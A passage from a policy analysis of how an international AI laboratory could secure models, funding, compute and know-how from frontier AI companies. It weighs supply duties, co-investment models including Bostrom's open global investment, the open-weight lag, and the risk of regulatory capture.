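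A legal duty to supply models would have to be specific, because a company could comply with a vague one by providing an old model, or the newest model through the public interface. The law would need to name the level of access for each kind of research, cover models that the company uses internally, and set a deadline for access before release. It should also list the permitted reasons for refusing. The rule that OpenAI may not withhold evidence from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable would be a good starting point for that list. Member states would also have to promise not to block the supply themselves, for example through export controls.

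Companies would need some right to suspend access, since a laboratory can leak or distil a model. OpenAI acted against Cursor because of what Cursor's new owner had done elsewhere, but a treaty could require a stronger justification. For example, a company could suspend access immediately if it had evidence of theft or misuse, but an independent panel would have to confirm the suspension within a few weeks or restore access.

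Escrow would protect the laboratory if a company ignored its duty or went bankrupt. A trusted third party would hold a copy of the weights and the software needed to run them, and release them to the laboratory only in circumstances that the treaty defined. Ho and colleagues mention a similar institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, which keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium for member states that cannot buy reactor fuel because of exceptional circumstances. Unlike stored uranium, a frontier model can be out of date within a year, so the company would have to deposit every new model, and each deposit would give thieves another target. The laboratory could use the deposited models to finish and check its existing research, but it would still need another source for newer ones.

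Using several suppliers is the simplest protection against one withdrawing access, and it worked for Cursor. It would suit the Frontier AI Collaborative, whose users mostly need a good model and could switch to another company's or to one with publicly available weights. It would do much less for the AI Safety Project. If OpenAI withdrew, researchers could not use Anthropic's models to find out whether OpenAI's were safe, so every company that a safety laboratory was meant to study would need an enforceable duty to supply it.

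## Companies and states as co-investors

Companies can invest in a public laboratory, or states can buy shares in AI companies. Both arrangements give the partners a stronger reason to stay than a supply agreement would, because investors usually lose money if they withdraw. In either case, the partners have to decide how much say each investor gets.

### A European laboratory with private partners

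*Building CERN for AI*, published in January 2025 by the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, is the fullest plan for a public laboratory with private investors. The founders would include EU countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would work on "trustworthy general-purpose AI" and borrow its methods from ARPA, the American defence research agency. Each programme director would get five to seven years and a lot of freedom to pursue one ambitious goal, usually by paying teams at universities and companies. The laboratory would keep sensitive or very large projects in-house.

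In 2024, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated in *CERN for AI* that the proposed laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The sum looked very large beside Europe's existing machines. The EU's eight shared supercomputers then held about 32,000 AI chips in total, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The budget looks smaller now that Anthropic has raised about $81 billion in a single share sale.

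Most of the money would have to come at the start, from the EU budget, national governments and private partners. The think tank expects two kinds of company to pay upfront. Data-centre operators would pay to win a large, long-term customer, and might offer favourable prices in return. Chip makers or drug companies might pay to use the laboratory's secure computers. Later income would come from companies that fund single programmes, from licences for the laboratory's models, and from renting out spare computing power. This income is hard to predict, so the plan calls for conservative budgeting. AI chips last about four years on average, so the founders would need a second large round of money soon after the first three years.

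### What the private partners would get

Under the International Center for Future Generations' proposal, companies would pay but have no vote. The board would consist of political representatives of the member countries, and companies could only advise it. The center prefers an openly political board to one that looks neutral but is influenced by interest groups behind the scenes. It would also limit the politicians' power, because governments that controlled individual programmes might steer money to their own industries. Strategic decisions could require a supermajority of all full members and another of the founding members. Companies would also pay without voting in Intelsat for AGI, whereas CAIRNE would refuse their money altogether.

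In place of votes, a company that funds a programme with money, staff or data would receive partial rights to the intellectual property. How large a part is left to negotiation. Access to the models could be worth more, and this would depend on how dangerous they are:

- The laboratory would publish its early models, so that anyone could build on them.
- Once publication became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified firms in exchange for programme funding.
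- For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and sell only the use of the model, through a product team of its own.

While the laboratory publishes its models, every firm gets the same models whether or not it pays. Paying gives a firm a clear advantage only at the licensing stage, and after that it becomes an ordinary customer. A drug company that mainly wants secure computing may not mind. A frontier AI company would be helping a competitor in which it had no vote, so it would have little reason to invest unless it also sold the laboratory something, such as computing power. Juijn and colleagues would accept private money only after rigorous screening.

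### How joint undertakings divide votes and results

The proposed legal form is a joint undertaking, a body in which public and private members can fund and run research together. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to create one by regulation, so national parliaments don't need to ratify it. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that the think tank commissioned, compared six legal models, including CERN's, and found that a joint undertaking was the best fit. A joint undertaking can offer competitive salaries and, if its board agrees, share profits among its members.

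A joint undertaking can also start quickly. EuroHPC, the one behind the EU's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it chose restrictive hiring rules, and European auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023, well short of its target.

Joint undertakings give private members very different shares of the vote. At EuroHPC, the Commission and the participating states hold all the votes on the governing board. The private members are industry associations, which advise but don't vote. ECSEL, an electronics programme that ran from 2014 to 2021, gave the Commission, the states and the industry associations a third of the votes each. In the Innovative Medicines Initiative, the drug industry's association held half the votes, and its member companies roughly matched the EU's money, mostly with staff time and laboratory work. The proposed laboratory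 would follow EuroHPC in giving private members no vote. Judging by the medicines programme, it could probably keep that rule only while companies paid a small part of the costs.

Intellectual property would need a new arrangement. Under the EU's usual research grants, the participant that produces a result owns it. Project partners may use it free of charge to finish their own part of the project, and on fair and reasonable terms if they need it to exploit their own results. That would suit programmes spread over universities and firms, but not the large in-house models, because the laboratory can license only what it owns. A company that lent staff to an in-house project would want its share agreed beforehand.

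By late 2026, the Commission had taken up parts of this plan without creating the laboratory. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres that public and private investors would build together. The fund is close in size to the plan's €25 billion. However, the gigafactories would supply computing power to outside users and have no research programme of their own. RAISE passes on access that companies donate.

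EFAI comes closest, because it is a publicly owned laboratory with private partners. But it is not a joint undertaking, and its budget is just over €1 billion over five years, or about €200 million a year. The think tank's plan would spend at least €10 billion a year, which is at least 50 times as much. Even if EFAI's budget excludes the states' 100 million hours of processor time a year, and each hour is worth €3, EFAI would have only a twentieth of the proposed budget.

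### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model in which one or more ordinary firms develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide buy their shares. He sees this as an improved version of the present situation. He does not claim great confidence in the model, and says he worked it out so that people could compare it with the alternatives.

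Bostrom's main example is a single American firm, "AGI Corp". It lists on a stock exchange and sells shares to buyers in every country, including rivals of the United States, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Governments could help it gain a large lead by giving it tax breaks or restricting competitors' access to chips, and the US government could waive antitrust law to let it buy those competitors. A version with several companies would leave out this help and look much like today's market. Bostrom does not favor either version.

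Different classes of share would carry the same right to profits but different numbers of votes. In the example, which uses illustrative numbers, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The other classes could be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties. If every other share were Class A, Class C shareholders entitled to just over 0.1% of the profits could outvote everyone else.

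The host government would keep its ordinary powers over the company. It could ban a product, stop the development of stronger models until they met a safety standard, or insist on vetting the staff. Other governments could vote their shares and regulate the company's products in their own countries.

In return for investors' trust, the United States would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom suggests several ways to deter it from breaking that promise. The company could hold some of its intellectual property and data centres abroad, where Washington could not seize them. Foreign governments could also hold keys to the American data centres. For example, nine countries could each send the machines a signed message at regular intervals, and the machines would run only while at least four messages arrived. The machines would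 keep running if five countries withheld their messages, but six could stop the company until they were satisfied that the United States was respecting their rights. Bostrom puts most weight on self-interest, since rich and powerful shareholders, including Americans, would fight a seizure that cost them money.

### Why Bostrom prefers it to CERN or Intelsat

A CERN or an Intelsat for AGI would require governments to negotiate a treaty and find a very large amount of money, and AGI might arrive before the negotiations ended. A share sale could use existing company law, and private investors already fund the companies. Today's companies would also resist a share sale less than they would resist a public competitor with superior resources. Bostrom adds that contract work for an Intelsat would probably appeal to them less than running their own projects.

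He objects to a CERN in particular on grounds of security and speed. CERN can welcome scientists from everywhere because particle physics doesn't need to be kept secret, but an AGI project with staff from dozens of countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would struggle to stop espionage. It might also work more slowly than a company. He acknowledges that none of the three models would stop rival projects without a separate ban. If states became willing to give up their own projects for a joint laboratory, he thinks they might do the same for a company, though he allows that a laboratory could be easier for China to accept.

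His legal argument is that shares can protect foreign partners better than a treaty. In American law, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and the other country then has no remedy in American courts. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop the bomb again by itself. Shares are private property, so the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects them by requiring due process and fair compensation, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

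This protects investors' money better than their influence. If the US government took over AGI Corp and paid the market price, foreign shareholders would be compensated but would lose their say in AGI, which was half of what they had bought. Export controls could also deny them the company's best models even if they kept their shares. Bostrom thinks the United States might restrict exports in this way, and that China might therefore keep its own project even if it held a large stake. He claims only that owning shares would give a rival somewhat less reason to race.

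He concedes that an organization like Intelsat would have two advantages. A joint venture of governments might seem a more legitimate way to introduce such a technology than a foreign corporation. Other countries would also prefer a body whose profits the United States did not tax first, since a company pays most of its tax where it is based.

### The inequality comparison

Bostrom also argues that open share ownership would be less unequal than a project owned by the United States. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. The calculation ranks the world's people from the smallest owner to the largest and plots their cumulative share of ownership against their cumulative share of the population. If B is the area under this curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B.

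Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they own the whole project in equal shares, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area beneath it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B is 0.021 and the Gini coefficient is 0.958, or about 0.96.

There is no direct figure for the Gini coefficient of share ownership worldwide, but Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 from data on wealth. The estimate is higher than the coefficient for all the world's wealth, which was 0.889 in 2022, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of total wealth.

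Assuming equal stakes for all Americans is generous to the project he argues against. If the Gini coefficient among Americans were 0.5 instead of 0, the world coefficient would rise to 0.979. Equal influence is even less likely than equal profits. Only a few leaders in Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Truman learned of it after Roosevelt died.

The figure for shares depends on AGI Corp's owners resembling the owners of shares in general, but a new company belongs largely to its founders, staff and early backers. In its November listing, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to UA.News' *Сінгапурський фонд GIC має намір зберегти інвестиції в ШІ-компанію Anthropic*. That was about 5% of the company, counting stock options and similar securities. Part of the rest belongs to technology firms and investment funds, which themselves have many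 owners.

Concentrated ownership at the top changes the result only slightly. If the Gini coefficient is 0.91 for ordinary shareholders, it rises to 0.92 when a handful of insiders own 10% of the company, roughly what Anthropic's seven founders hold. The insiders would need to own about 53% before the company became as unequal as the American project with equal stakes. The comparison therefore holds up fairly well for profits.

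Wide share ownership may not spread votes widely. If insiders' shares carried 1,000 votes each and other shares carried one, insiders would pass 53% of the voting power by owning little more than 0.1% of the company. Even without special share classes, fund managers cast many of the votes on investors' behalf. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom likens this to representative democracy, in which citizens also choose who will decide for them, but people with more money have more say in who votes for shareholders.

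A bigger limitation is that the comparison is with an American project, whereas the laboratories he argues against would have many member countries. If a project's gains were split equally among everyone in its member countries, its Gini coefficient would be 1 minus those countries' share of the world's population. The second and third rows of the table use this rule, which he does not apply himself.

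| Who owns the gains | Share of world population | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans, equally | 4.2% | 0.96 |
| Everyone in the EU, equally | About 5.6% | About 0.94 |
| Everyone in the nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI, equally | About 9% | About 0.91 |
| The world's shareholders, as they own shares now | Not applicable | 0.90–0.92 |

A laboratory whose members had a tenth of the world's population could therefore match open global investment, and one that included India or China could do much better. No real laboratory would divide its gains so evenly. Intelsat for AGI, for example, would give the United States 52% of the equity. Still, the Gini comparison is an argument against nationalisation in one country but only a weak one against an international laboratory.

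Taxes would spread the gains further under open global investment, because governments could tax the company and its shareholders and spend the money on people who own no shares. But the company would pay tax mainly to its host country, so most of the added benefit might again go to the United States.

### Two objections

Open global investment would make founders and early investors extremely rich and give them extra influence. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic says he declined to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he thought the company would add to the risk of extinction. He objects to a system that rewards those who did invest. The company closed its first day of trading at about 1,750 times that valuation, though later share sales would have diluted any stake he had bought.

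Bostrom replies that financial rewards in a market economy have never corresponded to a person's effect on extinction risk, and that society should hesitate to retroactively confiscate what people earned under the existing rules. Moral praise and blame may be a better way to express the objection. Governments could also tax very large fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion or above 1% of GDP. A tax near 100% would amount to confiscation and contradict the model.

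The tax in his example would have little effect on Anthropic's founders. The seven of them together own 10% of the company, or roughly $25 billion each, which is far below both $1 trillion and 1% of American GDP (around $300 billion). The threshold would have to be much lower, and founders would then have reason to call the tax punitive. Another participant in the discussion proposes heavily diluting the existing owners, but that is hard to reconcile with a model whose selling point is secure property.

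The model also leaves the most dangerous work to companies. Bostrom answers that both the company and its host government can veto a project, whereas a government laboratory needs only the government's approval. Government officials may also abuse their position, just as company managers may. Where regulation is too slow, the state could place its own people inside the company or form a partnership with it.

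The double veto is an advantage over nationalisation, but it works less well if several companies compete. If one firm turns down a harmful product, a rival may sell it, and only the government can then keep the product off the market. MacAskill's plan for Forethought is based on the view that most of the benefit of an international project comes from its monopoly and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Open global investment with several companies gives up the monopoly. With one company, it could have both if foreign shareholders, with their keys to the data centres, could restrain the US government in practice.

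Protecting investors can also conflict with protecting everyone else. A government that can halt a model for safety reasons can destroy much of the company's value without expropriating it, so investors will want assurances against that too. The influential shareholders who are supposed to resist confiscation would have the same financial reason to resist a shutdown, even a justified one.

### Where governments already own shares

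Some foreign states already invest in private AI companies without a formal model for doing so. Abu Dhabi's investment firm MGX holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and its Anthropic stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion after the listing, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Singapore's sovereign fund, GIC, put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three funding rounds, UA.News reported. At the listing price, its holding was worth about $15 billion, or 1% of the company. The return is excellent, but a 1% holder has little influence on what Anthropic builds. Both states also had billions to invest before the listing, which most countries do not.

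Business partners also received shares. Before the listing, seven technology firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, planned to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock at the offer price, according to COINTURK's *Anthropic'e 26 milyar dolarlık yatırım planı*. This widens ownership somewhat, but it mostly ties Anthropic more closely to companies that already sell to it or compete with it.

The United States has become a shareholder too, though not yet in a frontier AI company. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the current administration has bought or sought a stake. Fifteen of these deals had closed, four had partly closed, and the rest had only been announced. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*, OpenAI and the government have discussed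 a stake that could go into a "public wealth fund", which the company proposed in April 2026, but they had not agreed on any terms by June.

Hill and Menke calculate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that a US sovereign fund holding 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would be worth about $800 billion. If the shares gained 10% a year and the government sold a tenth of its original holding each year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have nothing left. They consider this too little and want a permanent fund that pays out only its returns, as Norway's does.

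None of this would make the companies international. A fund for Americans would share the profits with the same 4.2% of the world's population as a national project would. Owning shares would also give the government a conflict of interest in some decisions. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, whom the Cato Institute cites, asks who would get a contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. If the government owned shares in a frontier AI company, it might have to decide whether to stop the release of a model on which the value of those shares depended.

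## Whether a laboratory could reach the frontier without the companies

Frontier development requires compute, researchers, data, unpublished know-how and, increasingly, AI systems that help with the research. Governments can leave the companies out only if they can get these inputs elsewhere. They would also have to keep getting them, because a laboratory that matched the best private model could be well behind a year later.

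Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that a laboratory could reach the frontier without the companies in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the Oxford blueprint. They think "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and chips that still could not sustain frontier development alone, could reach the frontier by pooling their resources, though staying there would probably cost much more.

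### Compute and what it costs

In October 2025, the United States had AI chips equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. Abecassis and colleagues take these figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Private companies own most of the American chips.

Europe is building more computing capacity. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, already runs 24,000 chips, and the EU plans five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. An international laboratory could not count on all of this capacity, because the think tank behind the European plan for a CERN for AI expects the EU to control only a share of the gigafactories' computing time equal to its share of the funding. In practice the chips will come from American designers, so even a laboratory without frontier companies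 would depend on Nvidia or AMD and on American export policy.

The European plan's budget of €30–35 billion equals about a third of the EU's seven-year research fund, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment*. It is one of the largest public budgets that anyone has worked out for such a laboratory. The table compares it with private spending, assuming an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

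| Project | Stated amount | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI, without the states' processor time | Just over €1 billion over five years | About 0.23 billion |
| European plan for a CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | 11.5–13.4 billion |
| Stargate data centres for OpenAI, as announced | More than $100 billion a year | More than 100 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, capital spending planned for 2026 | About $725 billion | 725 billion |

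The four companies' total, which Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results, is 54 to 63 times what the European laboratory would spend in a year. A ten-cent change in the exchange rate would alter the ratio by less than 10%.

This ratio is a poor guide to whether the laboratory could train a frontier model. It compares one laboratory with four companies, and much of their spending pays for machines that answer customers' requests or that other firms rent. Stargate, a joint venture that builds data centres for one frontier company, OpenAI, is a closer comparison. It would spend roughly seven to nine times as much as the European laboratory, though its data centres would also have to serve ChatGPT's users.

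The projected cost of training looks more manageable. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run to cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. They expect the cost of the leading chip cluster to rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. The European plan sets aside about €25 billion ($29 billion) for data centres, which would more than cover the leading cluster of 2028.

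But these projections assume that costs will keep growing at past rates, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and the blueprint warns that this method is unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times the blueprint's figure. Belfield puts the cost of a leading cluster in 2028 at $10–100 billion, and the plan would cover only the lower part of that range. The projections also give the price of only one run or cluster, whereas a frontier company may pay for several in a year, as well as the experiments that come before them.

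Total spending matters more for staying at the frontier than for reaching it. Companies earn revenue from their data centres that helps pay for the next ones, while a laboratory would have to ask its member governments for more money. It would also be a small customer of chip manufacturers, with little bargaining power unless its members committed to purchases years in advance, as Belfield suggests, or put pressure on the manufacturers.

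### How close developers get with less compute

The best evidence that a laboratory could reach the frontier without the companies comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared them with closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points.

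Some of these models used relatively little compute. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The model scored 148.2 on the index, slightly above the 147.4 scored by xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Grok 4 used perhaps 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly 90 times as many as Kimi K2.5, although Epoch labels that estimate speculative. Jupiter could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about a week if its chips match the H100.

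A laboratory would need far more than that one week, because it would first have to find out what to run. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, as proof that clever design can bring a developer close to the frontier for less money. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* points out that DeepSeek's efficiency still depended on billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure, comparable to what Western laboratories had. Both can be right, since the final run may be cheap even if the experiments behind it are expensive. Some developers may also save compute by training on the output of closed models, but a public body could hardly do this in breach of the owners' terms.

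Four months is probably the low end of the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public with private benchmarks, suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for a public benchmark because they can see it in advance. All these figures also count from a closed model's release, though companies often use a model internally before then.

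Open-weight models are still useful despite the lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By contrast, they think nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

Companies made these models, which weakens the analogy with a public laboratory. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes GLM, can hire, fire and change direction quickly. Their success is good evidence that an organisation can follow the frontier closely on a smaller budget, but weaker evidence that one answering to nine or twenty governments could do the same.

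A laboratory could also start from a downloaded model instead of copying its developer's methods. It would begin perhaps four to eight months behind the frontier, without needing permission, and the supplier could not take the model back. But the laboratory could not rely on getting the next model. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous. This looks more plausible since Epoch's researchers used GLM 5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

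### Researchers, data and unpublished know-how

Researchers who can train frontier models are concentrated in the companies, but many of them come from countries other than the United States and China. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 work in or originally come from such countries. Abecassis and colleagues infer that bridge powers could "call home" a large share of them with good salaries, enough compute and a mission that researchers respect.

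This is harder than the figure of 87 suggests. The figure includes someone who left France twenty years ago and now works in California, and it does not show how many of the 87 would move. Citation counts also favor published ideas, often old ones, whereas a laboratory would need people who have recently kept a training run going on tens of thousands of chips. Many of those people publish little because their employers do not let them. Their unvested shares give them a further reason to stay.

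In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues wrote that Meta had struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant chips and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. So a developer can recover from a weak position fairly quickly, but Meta had far more money than any proposed laboratory.

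Data is a smaller obstacle. Most of the text used in training is on the public internet, where anyone can collect it. The expensive data is the material that companies pay experts to write and label, and companies keep it to themselves. Bridge powers could share the cost of producing such data, and they could add records that companies have not obtained, such as industrial measurements or material in neglected languages. Companies would still have one advantage, because they see every day where their products fail users.

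Unpublished know-how is harder to replace. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier companies protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, so a laboratory cannot look them up in patents. An open-weight release provides the finished model but usually not the data, the failed experiments or the reasons for each choice. A laboratory can rediscover methods or hire people who know them, though employees who bring a former employer's secrets could prompt a lawsuit.

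The blueprint recommends many small, exploratory projects and a few large training runs, aimed at finding new methods that do not depend on matching the companies' scale. This is sensible if current methods are about to reach a limit. But if a new method works, the companies can use it too, and they have more chips to use it with. The laboratory would have to keep the method secret from them, which is hard to reconcile with sharing results among its members.

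### Project Tapestry

Pooling works best if the partners can train one model without moving everything to one place. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is trying this in Project Tapestry. About 30 researchers and institutional partners planned it in Paris in May 2026, according to the Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. Each partner receives a shared base model, trains it further on its own data and machines, and returns the changed weights but not the raw data. A central team reviews and combines the changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. Partners can also keep their own versions.

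Christopher Nguyễn, one of the organisers, calls the aim "anti-capture". A partner that already holds the model and its own data loses little if another member changes its business strategy, so its independence depends on more than a contract.

The first results came on 1 September. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page reports that four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. Training continued when a site lost its connection. But when the sites combined their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished first and incorporated only a couple of the Australian site's updates.

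A laboratory whose members keep the chips they contribute in their own countries would lose performance by spreading the work over many sites, and its weakest partners might add little. These two small trials are not enough to establish how large the loss would be for a frontier model, but they suggest that a laboratory should prefer a few large sites to one in every member state.

Tapestry is a long way from the frontier. Its roadmap includes a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026 and a "frontier-scale effort" in the summer of 2027 or later, if compute, data and capital allow. Companies are also involved. The AI Alliance, whose chairman is a director at IBM, plans a governing board drawn from the major contributors, and people from Nvidia and AMD attended the Paris workshop. But frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are absent, so Tapestry is a useful trial of working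 without them.

### AI systems that speed up research

The main argument against an independent laboratory concerns the newest input, the use of AI models in AI research. A company can use a model in its own research months before selling it. If that model speeds up development of the next one, the company's lead grows, and the laboratory cannot close the gap by spending more on chips. Abecassis and colleagues themselves warn that AI able to match or surpass the top experts in AI research would leave followers further behind.

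Judging by Anthropic's own figures, the companies' use of such systems appears to be growing quickly. In September 2026, it said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, though, and the share of code a model writes does not measure how much faster the research goes. A company that wants investors and governments to take its progress seriously also has reasons to report a high figure.

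Outside evidence is less dramatic. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but each paper's original authors rejected the results. OpenAI claimed in September to have an "automated research intern", but a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

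No one has shown a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner. The clearest check is Epoch's index, where the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch had measured a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress is fast but not clearly speeding up. The check is imperfect because an acceleration that has only just begun may not show up in an index, and AI's help may be offsetting problems that get harder.

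The open-weight lag is a second check, since open models should fall further behind if the private advantage is growing. Epoch's average lag was three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The increase fits what pessimists predict, but it is too small to be conclusive.

A laboratory could also use AI to help with its research, either by running the best open-weight model or by paying for the best model on sale. Its disadvantage in AI assistance would then be only the difference between that model and the models companies keep to themselves. This disadvantage is modest while companies release their models within a few months. It would become severe if they held back their best research systems or barred a rival laboratory from using them, and they would have most reason to do so when those systems became decisive.

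### Rivals, suppliers and substitutes

Even if a laboratory can reach the frontier, it may not be the best use of the money. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) notes that people want a CERN for AI to do different and sometimes competing things. It separates these aims into five concepts and proposes to judge each with Porter's five forces. This business strategy tool considers how strong an organisation's rivals are, how easily new ones can enter, how much power its suppliers and customers have, and what people could use instead of its product.

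Those forces affect two kinds of laboratory very differently, although RAND does not make this comparison itself. A laboratory that trains general-purpose frontier models has rich rivals and few possible chip suppliers, some of which own shares in those rivals. Its members' ministries and firms can buy a commercial model or download a free one, so the laboratory has to offer something those substitutes lack, such as access that no foreign government can cut off, or reliability high enough for factories and hospitals.

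A laboratory that studies safety faces much less competition. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the AI industry spends only about 2% of its research budget on safety, so plenty of work is neglected and most of it is not available free elsewhere. But the laboratory needs to examine the newest models, and it depends on the companies that own them for access.

### Which role each input favours

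The inputs point towards different roles for the companies:

| Input | Role it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Co-investor | Governments can buy enough chips for a strong model, but private money would help them keep buying; the investors could be chip makers or data-centre operators |
| Researchers | Contractor | They keep their employer, colleagues and shares |
| Data | Excluded | Most of it is public, and governments can commission or pool much of the rest |
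| Unpublished know-how | Absorbed | A contractor can apply its methods without handing them over |
| AI systems for research | Supplier, if the best models are on sale; otherwise absorbed | A company has little reason to sell a competitor its most useful internal system |

A laboratory can't decide the companies' role separately for each input, because a company that governments have shut out of frontier work is unlikely to lend them its engineers. It has to decide how far behind the frontier it is willing to be. If a lag of about six months is acceptable, as it may be for public services and much scientific work, the laboratory can start from open-weight models, buy its own chips and leave the frontier companies out. If it has to lead, so that it can slow down for safety without being overtaken, it needs the companies' know-how and internal models, and governments will have to absorb the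 companies or hire them on terms that include both.

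## Profit motives and regulatory capture

If governments absorb or hire the companies to get their know-how and internal models, the laboratory will depend on people who may profit from its decisions. It could choose research that mainly helps the companies' products, or play down a danger that would delay a launch.

### What capture means and how it happens

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body is steered towards the interests of the firms it oversees or depends on. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers special interests that affect "state intervention in any of its forms". Both definitions cover the capture of a publicly funded laboratory, even if it regulates nobody.

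Regulatory capture occurs when the laboratory makes a decision that helps a company at the public's expense, and that it would not have made on independent advice. Influence alone is not capture, since an Anthropic engineer who tells the laboratory that one of its tests is broken may be right. Nobody has to take a bribe for capture to occur, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, so it is hard to prove.

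Companies could steer a laboratory through five channels:

- Information: a company decides which incidents, test results and failed experiments to disclose.
- Staff: a researcher who hopes to return to OpenAI, or still owns its shares, has a reason not to antagonise it.
- Technical specifications: company experts may help decide which tests count, where a compute threshold lies or what a contractor must deliver. A small change of wording can determine whether a model passes, and few outsiders would notice.
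- Funding: a company that pays part of the budget can stop paying if it dislikes a decision.
- Board seats: a company with a vote can influence the budget, the choice of projects and the appointment of the director.

According to *Law Proofing the Future*, regulatory capture is more likely where innovation is rapid, industry knows much more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of AI. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it, and those companies have their own interests at stake. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, showed such deference when he told CNN that "Congress is obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier". Scripps News reported his remarks in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

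### Which channels each role leaves open

The table applies the five channels to the pure form of each role.

| Role of the companies | Information | Staff | Specifications | Funding | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Open | Open | Mostly closed | Closed | Closed |
| Absorbed | Open, through former company managers | Open | Open | Mostly closed after a buyout | Open if former owners get seats |
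| Contractor | Open | Open | Open unless the laboratory has its own experts | Closed, though the laboratory may come to depend on one contractor | Closed |
| Supplier | Wide open | Open | Partly open, through the terms of access | Open if the company donates access | Closed |
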